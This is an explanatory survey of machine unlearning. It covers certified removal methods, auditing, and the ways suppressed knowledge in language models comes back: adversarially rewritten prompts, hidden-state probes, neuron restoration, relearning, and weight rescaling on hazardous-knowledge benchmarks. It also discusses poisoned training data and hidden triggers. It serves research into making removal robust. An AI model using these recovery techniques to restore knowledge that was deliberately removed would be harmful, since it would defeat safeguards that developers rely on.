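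The proof for SISA assumes that deletion requests are independent of the random split, but here the requests depended on published answers that revealed the split. Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after a request arrives, don't have this weakness. If a company looked for the false note because A kept answering "590", its deletion request would also be adaptive, because it would depend on A's answers.

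Gupta and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with real image classifiers. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. This made those shards' models measurably less accurate than the others, a gap that retraining would not produce. Adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. They also proved that a guarantee survives adaptive requests if the published answers reveal little enough about the system's random choices, but they say the numbers in the theorem are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

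### Certificates for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, so the Newton proof does not apply. Most earlier certificates for such networks assumed a smooth loss and needed to know how smooth it was, which is hard to work out for a modern network. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss with a method called noisy fine-tuning. One version works as follows:

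1. If the list of weights is longer than a chosen limit, C₀, scale it down to that length.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained data, scale it down to a limit C₁ if necessary, and take a training step.
3. Add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guarantee holds, then fine-tune on the retained data without noise.

To see why this works, imagine applying the same steps to a model retrained without the false note. After step 1, the two models can be at most 2C₀ apart. The limit on gradients stops any later step from separating them by much, and each round of noise blurs the remaining difference. The final fine-tuning uses only retained data and so cannot bring the note's influence back. For T noisy steps with step size η, the method needs noise with variance

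σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

on every weight, so halving ε doubles the standard deviation of the noise.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 20,000 weights. They removed a random 10% of the training images with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning | Saving |
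|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 23% |

The noise reduced accuracy to almost zero at first, but the network recovered faster than a new one could learn. The advantage over retraining was smaller in a more accurate system, which combined a fixed network trained on public images with three trainable layers. This system took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy on a task with 100 kinds of object, while retraining took 34 passes.

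Larger networks may not recover the accuracy they lose to the noise. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Every weight receives noise, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 4 million weights, it is about 2,000 times the typical noise on one weight, while the limit on the gradient stays the same.

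They also explain why a stronger proof can be a drawback. The original certificate holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If 100 steps reliably turned the old model into a good one, the certificate would imply that 100 steps from random weights work nearly as well, so the company could retrain from scratch in 100 steps. The method therefore can't guarantee both good accuracy and less training than retraining from scratch.

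Dolgova and Stich instead add noise to one block of weights at a time, and they replace the worst-case distance between the old model and the retrained one with an estimate. In a test that removed one kind of object from an image classifier, their method reached 83.4% accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

The new certificate holds only if the estimated distance is right. The estimates came from ten pairs of training runs, which take far more computation than retraining once, so the method saves computation only if the company can reuse the estimate for many deletions. A different kind of deletion needs a new estimate. An estimate based on random deletions might be badly wrong for a set of poisoned examples chosen to move the model as far as possible.

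### Limiting influence before training

Differential privacy limits the influence of every example in advance, so the company doesn't have to change the model when it later wants to remove an example. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability that training produces a model in any given set by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The usual method for neural networks limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step.

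If A's training had been private in this sense, the original A would already be statistically close to a model trained with any single example left out. This limit on each example's influence would also apply to anything made from A without using the training data again, including model B.

For a group of k examples, the largest probability ratio becomes e^(kε), and δ becomes ke^(kε)δ. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/100,000 per example.

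| Examples removed | Largest probability ratio | δ for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^0.1 = 1.11 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | e^0.3 = 1.35 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | e^10, about 22,000 | Above 1, so there is no guarantee |

The guarantee would still cover the false note's 3 examples well, but not an attacker's 100. To cover those, the company would have to choose a much smaller ε per example before training, which would add more noise and make the model less accurate for everybody.

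This loss can be severe. In Koloskova and colleagues' task with 100 kinds of object, private training never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with ε relaxed to 50 for the whole forget set. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of supporting 10 removals from a classifier of house numbers. At an ε of about 0.1, a fully private network was 22.7% accurate, while a private network with a separate last layer, from which they removed examples by the Newton step, was 71.2% accurate. The first part had to be equally private in both networks, but the separate last layer needed much less noise and could partly correct for the noisy features it received.

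### Why the model and the deleted examples are not enough

The Newton step and noisy fine-tuning both depend on information about the retained data. A method that needed only the trained model and the examples to forget would be more convenient, especially if the company has already discarded everything else. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) calls this forget-only unlearning and proves that it cannot work for every learning method, because two datasets can produce the same model and yet need different models after the same deletion.

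The main example is a threshold learner. For instance, software might learn the cost above which a repair needs a manager's approval by taking the lowest cost among past repairs that needed approval.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of repairs that needed approval | 200, 300, 900 | 200, 800, 900 |
| Threshold learned | 200 | 200 |
| Threshold after retraining without the repair at 200 | 300 | 800 |

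In both cases the unlearning program receives the threshold 200 and a request to delete the repair at 200. Because these inputs are identical, it must give the same answer for both datasets. An answer of 300 is wrong for the second dataset, and an answer of 800 is wrong for the first. The company's maximum cost is hard to update after a deletion for the same reason, but its average cost is not.

Answering at random does not help much. The proof first rules out programs that ignore their input, by requiring that a program asked to delete nothing leaves the model roughly where it was, say with probability at least 99%. Now draw a small region around 300 and another around 800, so that the two do not overlap. The program's answer can't be in both regions, so it must miss at least one of them at least half the time. But a retrained model put through the same program, with nothing to delete, misses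 its own region at most 1% of the time. The probability of a miss is therefore at least 50 times as high after unlearning as after retraining, and with δ = 0 this means

ε ≥ ln 50 ≈ 3.9

The limit gets worse with more datasets. If 1,000 datasets produce the same model before the deletion but 1,000 well-separated models when retrained after it, the region around at least one of those models receives no more than a thousandth of the program's answers. A model retrained on the corresponding dataset lands there 99% of the time, so the ratio is at least 990 and ε is at least 6.9. Radić and colleagues prove the result for Rényi divergence, a more general measure that includes this one as a limiting case.

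The problem also affects standard methods such as the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes of points with the widest possible gap. Radić and colleagues show that two datasets that gave the same model can require arbitrarily different weights after a single point is deleted. A forget-only method that adds a fixed amount of noise therefore can't guarantee any finite ε for all datasets.

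A learner can escape the limit by storing more. In the extreme case, it could hide the whole training set inside the model, and the unlearning program could read it back and retrain. Radić and colleagues calculated how much information about the data a model must carry to support later deletions. For the threshold learner, let N be the number of possible values, n the number of training examples, and m the largest number of deletions, with n at least 2m. In the setting they analyse, the model must carry

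- log(N/n) bits for ordinary learning
- Ω(m log(N/n)) bits for forget-only unlearning

where Ω means "at least a constant times", as long as the unlearning errors are small. The reason is that deleting the lowest example reveals the next one, deleting both reveals the one after that, and so on. A model that gives the right answer to all of these requests must contain the positions of all those examples. The proof adds up the new information in each answer, counting nothing twice, and subtracts an allowance for errors.

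With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 possible values, ordinary learning keeps log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. Supporting 100 deletions without errors takes at least 1,000 bits, and supporting 500 takes at least 5,000. A single threshold can't hold this much, so the learner would have to output more than a threshold. For ridge regression, a standard linear method, Radić and colleagues constructed datasets for which the ordinary model is always all zeros and so contains no information about the dataset. Supporting the deletion of even one example from these datasets takes about 0.2 bits per training example.

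Saving information outside the model does not remove the need for memory. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) considers data in which every possible item appears either once or twice. When somebody deletes one copy, the system needs a record of whether another remains, which takes one bit per possible item. In 2025 Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues proved more general lower bounds on memory, mainly for exact unlearning. These depend on the eluder dimension of the set of models the learner chooses from. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. Their bounds are not specific to forget-only unlearning and are the same for all learners that choose from the same set. Radić and colleagues' bounds depend on the particular learner and the requests, and also cover approximate unlearning and tasks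 such as regression.

Forget-only unlearning might still work for a language model. Large networks memorise some of their training data, and nobody knows whether an unlearning program could use that memory to work out the right result. But a general guarantee for a method that uses only A and the 3 examples requires showing that A contains the information the method needs.

### Keeping data in order to delete it

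Full removal can therefore require a company to keep data it doesn't need to run its model. Once the company deletes its repair notes, it can no longer retrain A without the false one or fine-tune A on the rest. It may have to keep everyone's records for as long as it uses the model, so that it can remove one person's data on request.

The Newton step needs the gradient of the false note, so the company must update the model before destroying the note. Noisy fine-tuning uses only the retained data, so it still works if the note is already gone.

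Some methods store summaries instead of records. The company could compute the Hessian during training and avoid most of the computation in a later Newton step. For a model with 1,000 weights, the Hessian is a table of a million numbers. But the false note contributed to the table, so the company would have to correct the table too. Storing the information inside the model, as forget-only unlearning would require, gives anyone who obtains the model more information to extract.

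*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) tries to ease the conflict by changing the guarantee. The usual definition protects the deleted data even from an attacker who has all the retained data. The paper instead considers an attacker who can obtain only what the system has stored, so a system that stores less has less to protect. Its algorithm for linear classification learns from a selected part of the data and stores only that part. This suits a duty to delete. However, the result doesn't have to match a model retrained on every remaining record, so the false note could still have affected which true notes the system kept.

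Differential privacy avoids the need to keep records, but only for as many deletions as the company planned for before training.

### Auditing the guarantee

A mathematical guarantee can fail in practice because the software has a bug or the model doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. Auditors look for such failures with membership inference, a way of guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A model's confidence in the correct answer tends to be higher for examples it was trained on. An auditor can train many models with an example and many without it, record each model's confidence, and fit a bell curve to each group's results. If the confidence of the model being audited better fits the curve for models trained with the example, the auditor guesses that the example was in its training data.

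Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use such guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε. They choose a set of candidate batches and include a random half in the training data. After training, they run the unlearning method on that half. The auditor then uses the unlearned model to guess whether each batch was in the training data, skipping any that are too uncertain. Under perfect unlearning, these guesses would be no better than chance.

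For a single yes-or-no guess that is right with probability p, the calculation is simple. Both possible models should be within ε of the same retrained model, so they should be within 2ε of each other, which gives

ε ≥ ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

If the auditor is right 90% of the time, ε must be at least 1.1. Sarmasarkar and colleagues have the auditor guess many batches at once, which can reveal much larger values of ε, and repeat the process to get bounds with 95% confidence. The table shows their results for an image classifier, with batches chosen at random, and a small text model.

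| Method | Does a proof apply? | Lower bound on ε, images | Lower bound on ε, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning with certified settings | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data | No | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then fine-tuning | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| A Newton-style update with noise | Only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.2 |

A certificate can be misleading when its assumptions fail. The proof for the Newton-style update assumes a convex loss. Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the update to a neural network, which doesn't meet that assumption, and it had the worst result for images.

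The result of about 0 for noisy fine-tuning is much weaker evidence. The audit still found nothing when the target ε was relaxed to 100,000, at which the certificate guarantees practically nothing. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the audit misses what remains. The audit also could not have produced a figure like 81.5, because with only six large batches and 100 runs, even perfect guessing would have given a bound of only about 3.2.

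A failed attack can therefore mean either that removal worked or that the audit used too few runs. An older type of audit, which compares two models at a time, gives a lower bound on ε of 0 after ten runs even if every guess is right. Even on two simple convex problems with a certified ε of 5, it established lower bounds of only 0.29 and 1.45. A better attack might raise those bounds. The main audit covers only guarantees with δ = 0, and it has to repeat training and unlearning dozens or hundreds of times, so it can't be used on models that take months to train.

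Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, argue that a yes-or-no membership test is too crude for approximate unlearning, which may remove only part of an example's influence. Their method scores how completely the model has unlearned each example, and needs only one extra trained model for comparison. They found that recent methods often removed too little and sometimes too much, leaving a model that responds differently to the deleted examples than to examples it has never seen. The score doesn't give a lower bound on ε, so it can't be used to check a certificate directly.

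Near copies can make a membership test fail, for the same reason that each copy has a low leave-one-out influence. If A answers "590" almost as often without one of the false note's 3 examples, an auditor can hardly tell whether that example was in the training data. The test would fail even on the original A, before the company had removed anything. To detect the note's influence, the auditor has to find all 3 examples and test them as a group.

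## Approximate unlearning in large models and what can still be recovered

Certified methods need a convex loss, heavy noise or many extra training runs, so developers of large language models mostly use approximate methods with no proof of removal. They write a loss that penalises the unwanted output, briefly fine-tune the model with it, and test the result.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a general form that covers most of these methods. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

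total loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The forget term uses the examples being removed. The retain term uses a small sample of the remaining data and keeps the model from getting worse at everything else. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

### Three forget terms

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer in a forget example. Ordinary training minimises −log p, so gradient ascent uses

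forget term = log p

Each step makes the answer less likely. If the company used this method on model A, the false note's 3 examples would form the forget set, and "590" would become less likely.

The problem is that log p has no lower bound. The push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, so it is weak while the model is confident in the answer and nears its maximum as p approaches zero. If training continues, the push stays strong and can wreck the model's other abilities.

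Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a brake. Let r be the probability of the whole answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. Then

forget term = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The gradient of this term is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier falls as follows.

| r | Strength of the push, relative to gradient ascent |
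|---|---|
| 1 (the start) | 100% |
| 1/1,000 | 67% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 18% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2% |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because a 20-token answer reaches that value when each token becomes ten times less likely. Two variants of NPO are SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

Representation misdirection (RMU), published by Li and colleagues in 2024, works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. Let h(x) be the hidden state at a chosen layer for text x, and h₀(x) the original model's. The method picks a random direction u and a size c, and uses

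forget term = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain term = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retained sample

When the model reads text like the forget set, later layers should receive something close to a fixed random vector, which they can't use to produce an answer. On other text, the hidden states should stay as they were before unlearning.

None of these losses trains the model to match the never-exposed twin. Suppose the twin would answer "590" 2% of the time. Gradient ascent drives the probability far below that, and NPO slows down at a point that depends on β. RMU gives A a random hidden state where the twin would have an ordinary one.

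### Distilling into a fresh model

A short fine-tune usually changes the weights very little. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, an essay by one of the researchers who proposed distillation as a remedy in 2025, argues that this is why suppressed abilities come back so easily. The structure behind the ability is still in the weights, so a little further training is enough to reconnect it to the output.

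Distillation trains a new model without carrying that structure over. The company would first suppress "590" in A, then train the new model from random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new model has no access to A's weights, so it does not inherit structure that no longer affects the outputs.

This takes far more training than a short fine-tune. It also depends on how well the first step worked, because the student can learn anything that still affects the teacher's outputs. If the suppressed A still overestimates repair costs in general, its student probably will too.

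### One word for two aims

People use "unlearning" both for removing the influence of particular examples and for stopping a model from stating a fact. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues describe a basic mismatch between what unlearning methods do and what people hope they will do for law and policy. The word's two meanings contribute to this mismatch.

For the false note, the two aims are nearly the same, since nothing else in A's training data contains the claim that the pump repair cost 590. They differ when the model could also have learned the fact elsewhere. In that case, the model may still answer correctly after complete removal, but someone who wants it to stop stating the fact would count that answer as a failure.

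Hu, Tian and colleagues make a related distinction between private details and general knowledge. Nobody can work out one person's postcode from another's, so a model that gives the right postcode must have learned it. Knowledge of how to attack computer systems overlaps heavily with ordinary knowledge of computer security, and a model could reconstruct some of the attack knowledge from harmless material.

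The main test collections fall at different points on this range. TOFU consists of questions about 200 invented authors, so the forget set is the only possible source of the answers. MUSE uses real news and books, and tests both whether a model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the aim there is to remove an ability regardless of what the model learned it from.

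### Near-perfect scores and high recovery rates

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compares six unlearning methods on TOFU. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on 4,000 questions and answers about the 200 authors, then applied each method to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Four of the methods change the weights. The other two, ICUL and SPUL, instead steer the model away from the answer by adding material to the prompt.

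TOFU's main measure of success, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with an otherwise identical model trained without data on the forgotten authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test on how strongly each model favours right answers over wrong ones. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

For the harder test, a second language model wrote prompts for the 40 questions about 2 of the authors. It used eight kinds of prompt, including role play, claims of authority, hypothetical questions and text to complete. When a prompt failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

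| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

Clever prompting explains only part of the gap. Prompts that just asked the question and requested a factual answer, with retries, had recovery rates of 78% to 83%. Forget quality measures the probabilities a model gives to prepared answers, and a model can match one trained without the forgotten data on that measure while still writing out the forgotten fact.

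The recovery rates are hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues give none for the twin. They count it as a recovery that SimNPO's model named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never read about him might well guess the same from his name. The scoring model also made mistakes. It gave a score of 0.739 to a reply that got both of the author's parents' jobs wrong, probably because the sentence was built like the right answer. A person who checked ten replies agreed with seven of the automatic decisions. Two of the three errors counted a wrong answer as a recovery, and the twin would often produce plausible wrong answers.

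Some replies can't be guesses. For example, the NPO model reproduced, almost word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his "rich visual imagery and sharp social commentary". So some of the material meant to be forgotten certainly remains, but the share of the 73% to 84% that reflects it is unknown.

Results also varied a lot with the form of the question. For three of the four methods, multiple-choice prompts succeeded in at most half of cases. Plain questions translated into seven other languages produced a leak in only 33 of 1,116 tries. Gupta and colleagues counted those leaks by word overlap with the correct answer, so this rate isn't comparable with the others.

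### Answers pushed to the bottom of the list

To avoid the guessing problem, Hu, Tian and colleagues trained a model on 400 fictional people, each with a random year of birth, blood type, postcode and nine-digit insurance number. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the records. A postcode has three letters and three digits, which allows about 17.6 million codes if any letter and any digit can appear, so the twin would almost never produce the right one.

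After gradient ascent with a retain term, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But it usually gave the correct character the lowest probability of any letter or digit. By starting from the least likely characters, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes.

Gradient ascent itself causes this. The never-exposed twin has no information about a digit, so on average it gives the right one a 10% probability, the same as the others. Ascent might push the right digit down to 0.001% and leave the other nine near 11%. The right digit then stands out as clearly as before, but as the least likely digit instead of the most likely. Compared with the twin, this removal goes too far, and it exposes the data just as stopping too early does.

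Reading these probabilities requires more access than most users have. Hu, Tian and colleagues assume an auditor who can inspect the model and knows which method the developer used. The weakness also differs from one found earlier, in which storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision brought back some general knowledge but barely worked on private details.

### Material that stays in the hidden states

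A model can hold information that doesn't affect its output. The output layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose one direction in A's last hidden state records whether the false cost applies, and a step in that direction adds 5 to every token's score. The hidden state then contains this information, but the information has no effect on what A writes.

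Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turned this into a theorem. Let ε measure how strongly the output layer responds to a direction, up to such constant shifts. Under assumptions about the noise in the hidden state,

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

information in the output ≤ ε²V

N and V both measure how much the secret moves the hidden state along that direction, and τ² is the variance of the noise there. Unlearning can set ε to 0 by changing only the output layer. Nothing about the secret can then be learned from the output through this direction, but the first limit does not change.

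To test whether this happens, researchers attached a new output layer, called a probe, to each layer of several unlearned models. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget set's questions and tested it on the other 20%. On the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, the probes usually recovered more than the models' own answers contained. One MUSE question asks when a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party. The NPO model answered 2004, while a probe three layers below its output gave the correct answer, 2005.

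Unlearning methods can rank differently on multiple-choice tests and probes. On the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31%, compared with about 42% for NPO and SimNPO. But the probes recovered substantially more from RMU than from the other two.

The probe is trained on most of the forget set, so some of its output may come from that training rather than from what the unlearned model retains. Running the same probe on a model that never learned the material would separate these two sources, but the main results don't include this comparison.

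Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the mechanism in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, their work for an Anthropic fellowship programme. They compared individual neurons before and after unlearning in publicly released models trained to forget the computer-security part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models scored close to 25% when choosing among four lettered options. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each option. Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

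According to 凤凰网, the methods hide answers in two ways. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR let the model compute the answer, then suppress it in the last layers. They do this partly by raising the activity of neurons that respond to all text, typically by 3 to 50 times. The methods that did best on the lettered test instead seem to make security-related text trigger a disturbance in the model's internal computation. For two of these methods, cancelling a single direction of that disturbance raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again.

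The ranking test alone doesn't show that the forget set's influence remains, since a model could have learned the same facts from other texts. The neuron experiments are better evidence that unlearning hid the answers rather than removing them, because such a small change couldn't restore an answer that a model had never learned.

### Small networks that researchers can read

Nobody can yet read the facts off a large model's weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied networks small enough to make this possible. Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula, such as "output 1 if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each condition in the formula appears as a visible pattern in the first layer's weights, so the researchers could check whether it was still there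 after unlearning.

They removed one condition by gradient ascent, by subtracting the change in weights that extra training on the condition would cause (a "task vector"), or by distillation. In distillation, a new network learned from its teacher on data without the condition. None of the resulting networks detected the condition. They then measured how far each network's pattern for the condition had moved, on a scale where 0 means it points the same way as before and 1 means it is unrelated. They also trained each network further, for up to 60 passes, until it again detected 80% of the cases.

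| Method | Change in the pattern | Passes to recover, training on the removed condition | Passes to recover, training only on the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.00 to 0.02 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 17 | None recovered |

Gradient ascent left the pattern practically intact. The removed condition could return even when further training contained no examples of it. Kodama and colleagues tested whether random drift caused this and found that the weights moved almost entirely along the same line as during unlearning. Their explanation is that the original weights suited all the conditions together, so training on the others tends to pull the network back toward them.

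The distilled networks, by contrast, did not recover the removed condition within 60 passes, even when trained on all of the original data, including that condition. The experiment used tiny networks and tidy formulas, so its results are weak evidence about language models. It does show that a network can stop detecting something while the weights that encode it hardly change.

### What comes back after further training

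A similar test for language models is usually called relearning. Researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and see how much of the rest returns. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this with MUSE's news articles. They scored how closely the model's continuation of an article matched the original, and the model scored 56.3 before unlearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
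|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM, a version of NPO built to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS, their own method | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Two of these models ended up well above 56.3, so the extra training must have taught them something new as well as restoring what they had lost. A model that had never read the articles would also improve, so a rise in the score alone does not prove that a model has recovered its memory of them.

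In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that removes most of this ambiguity. They gave an attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten, and scored the attacker only on other facts that couldn't be guessed from those. Fine-tuning on the first group restored accuracy on the second to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. Since the attacker never had the second group, those answers must have come from the model.

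Even training on unrelated material can raise the scores. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that five of six unlearned models did better on WMDP after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. One of the five also improved on a general knowledge test, so its gain may be unrelated to the forgotten material. When the researchers read the models' explanations, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate recovery as well as forgetting.

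### Absence does not guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the amount of information in a model can't by itself guarantee that relearning will be slow, so relearning speed isn't a reliable measure of how much information is left.

A model with two weights, a and b, and the output a × b shows why. The output is 1 when a = 1 and b = 1, and also when a = 10 and b = 0.1. A small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second version therefore learns about 50 times as fast, even though both contain the same information about the training data. Large models have many pairs of weights that can be rescaled against each other in this way. A guarantee based only on information would have to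 hold for the version that learns fastest.

Rosati and colleagues also built a model whose last layer multiplies its input by zero and returns a constant, so no decoder could recover the right answer from the output. The useful features in the earlier layers are untouched, and in one case a single training step restores the answers.

Conversely, a model can behave almost exactly as if it had never seen a bad example, even though the example's label can still be read from its weights. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and is also its output. It trains with a step size of 0.1, first on one bad example labelled +1 or −1, then on 99 good examples labelled 0. The bad example moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, and each good example shrinks it by a tenth, leaving it at about 0.000003 or −0.000003. The model would now take about as long to learn the bad label as one that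 had never seen it, but the sign of the weight still shows which label the bad example had.

Rosati and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of Deep Ignorance, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had filtered dangerous biology out of one version's training data and reported that this made the knowledge hard to add back. Rosati's team rescaled the weights of both versions without changing their outputs, then trained each on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

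| Version | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on the training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions and made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. On new questions, which better indicate what the model already knew, the filtered model still ended 6 points behind the unfiltered one. With three runs of each, that difference could be chance. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

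For the repair company, fast relearning is evidence of incomplete removal only if it is faster than the twin's. A model that never received the false note would also learn "590" quickly if somebody trained it on the note, because its earlier training already covered pumps and prices. By contrast, a developer who releases a model's weights to the public wants relearning to be slow even if nothing is left to recover, because anyone can train that model further.

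### When the forgotten data was poison

Poisoned examples planted by an attacker should make a good test of unlearning, because their effect is easy to measure and no other data causes it. In 2024 Pawelczyk and colleagues added several kinds of poisoned examples to the training data of image classifiers and language models, then applied unlearning methods using the exact list of those examples. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a lot of compute.

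One of their tests adds a small random pattern to some training images. A twin model that never trained on those images should not respond to that particular pattern, so the researchers know its result without training it. Any response that remains after unlearning comes from the poison.

Operators seldom have an exact list of the bad data. Goel and colleagues studied this problem in the same year and called it corrective unlearning. Most methods worked only when the developer had identified most of the manipulated data. This was true even of retraining from scratch, because the new model still learns from any bad data that wasn't flagged. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the flagged examples than to the others, had limited success when the developer had identified only a small part of the bad data.

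An exact method would fail in the same way because of the false note's 3 near copies. If the company finds only one of them and retrains on the other 19,999 examples, it removes the forget set perfectly, but A still answers "590" almost as often as before.

Suppression could do better here. Gradient ascent or NPO on the one known example lowers the probability of the answer itself, which the other two copies share. It would probably stop A from outputting "590" for this pump even if no one found those copies. It wouldn't reliably correct A's other estimates, and it is a poor fit for a hidden trigger the company hasn't discovered, because there is no known output to suppress.

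### Where suppression is enough, and what holds up best

If the harm lies in the answer, blocking the answer prevents it. The company runs A on its own servers, and customers see only the text. They can't fine-tune A, read its hidden states or restore its neurons, so they can't carry out most of the attacks above. Suppressing "590" today and retraining next month is a sensible plan, especially with a filter on the replies. The company should test A with many differently worded questions first, since customers can reword a question without special access. Suppression is not enough if the company publishes A's weights or has a legal duty to delete the data.

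Some newer methods target a model's internal layers. PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression) trains probes to extract the forgotten material from several layers and changes the model until even the best probe does badly. It beat the other methods on relearned news articles. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that, relative to SAM, PARS reduces word-for-word recall after relearning by 61% and factual recall by 19%, but the scores in their table give reductions of only 35% and 10%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO scored the same after relearning.

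*BLADE* (2026) reports almost no leakage on TOFU for its own method and for one called PDU, however many authors the models had to forget. Rewording the questions did not change the ranking of methods. The relearning tests were small, with a single run each. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) describes a method that tries to avoid damaging other abilities. Before each update, it finds the patterns in the model's activity that many texts share and leaves them out, so that the update affects only what is specific to the unwanted facts.

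No common test compares all of these methods. So far, the methods that best resist recovery are those that never put the unwanted material into the final weights, such as distillation into a fresh network. Anthropic is experimenting with a related design called GRAM, which applies gradient routing to extra neurons in every layer, with a removable module for each category of risky knowledge. The results are preliminary, and the company has not used the method in any of its released models.

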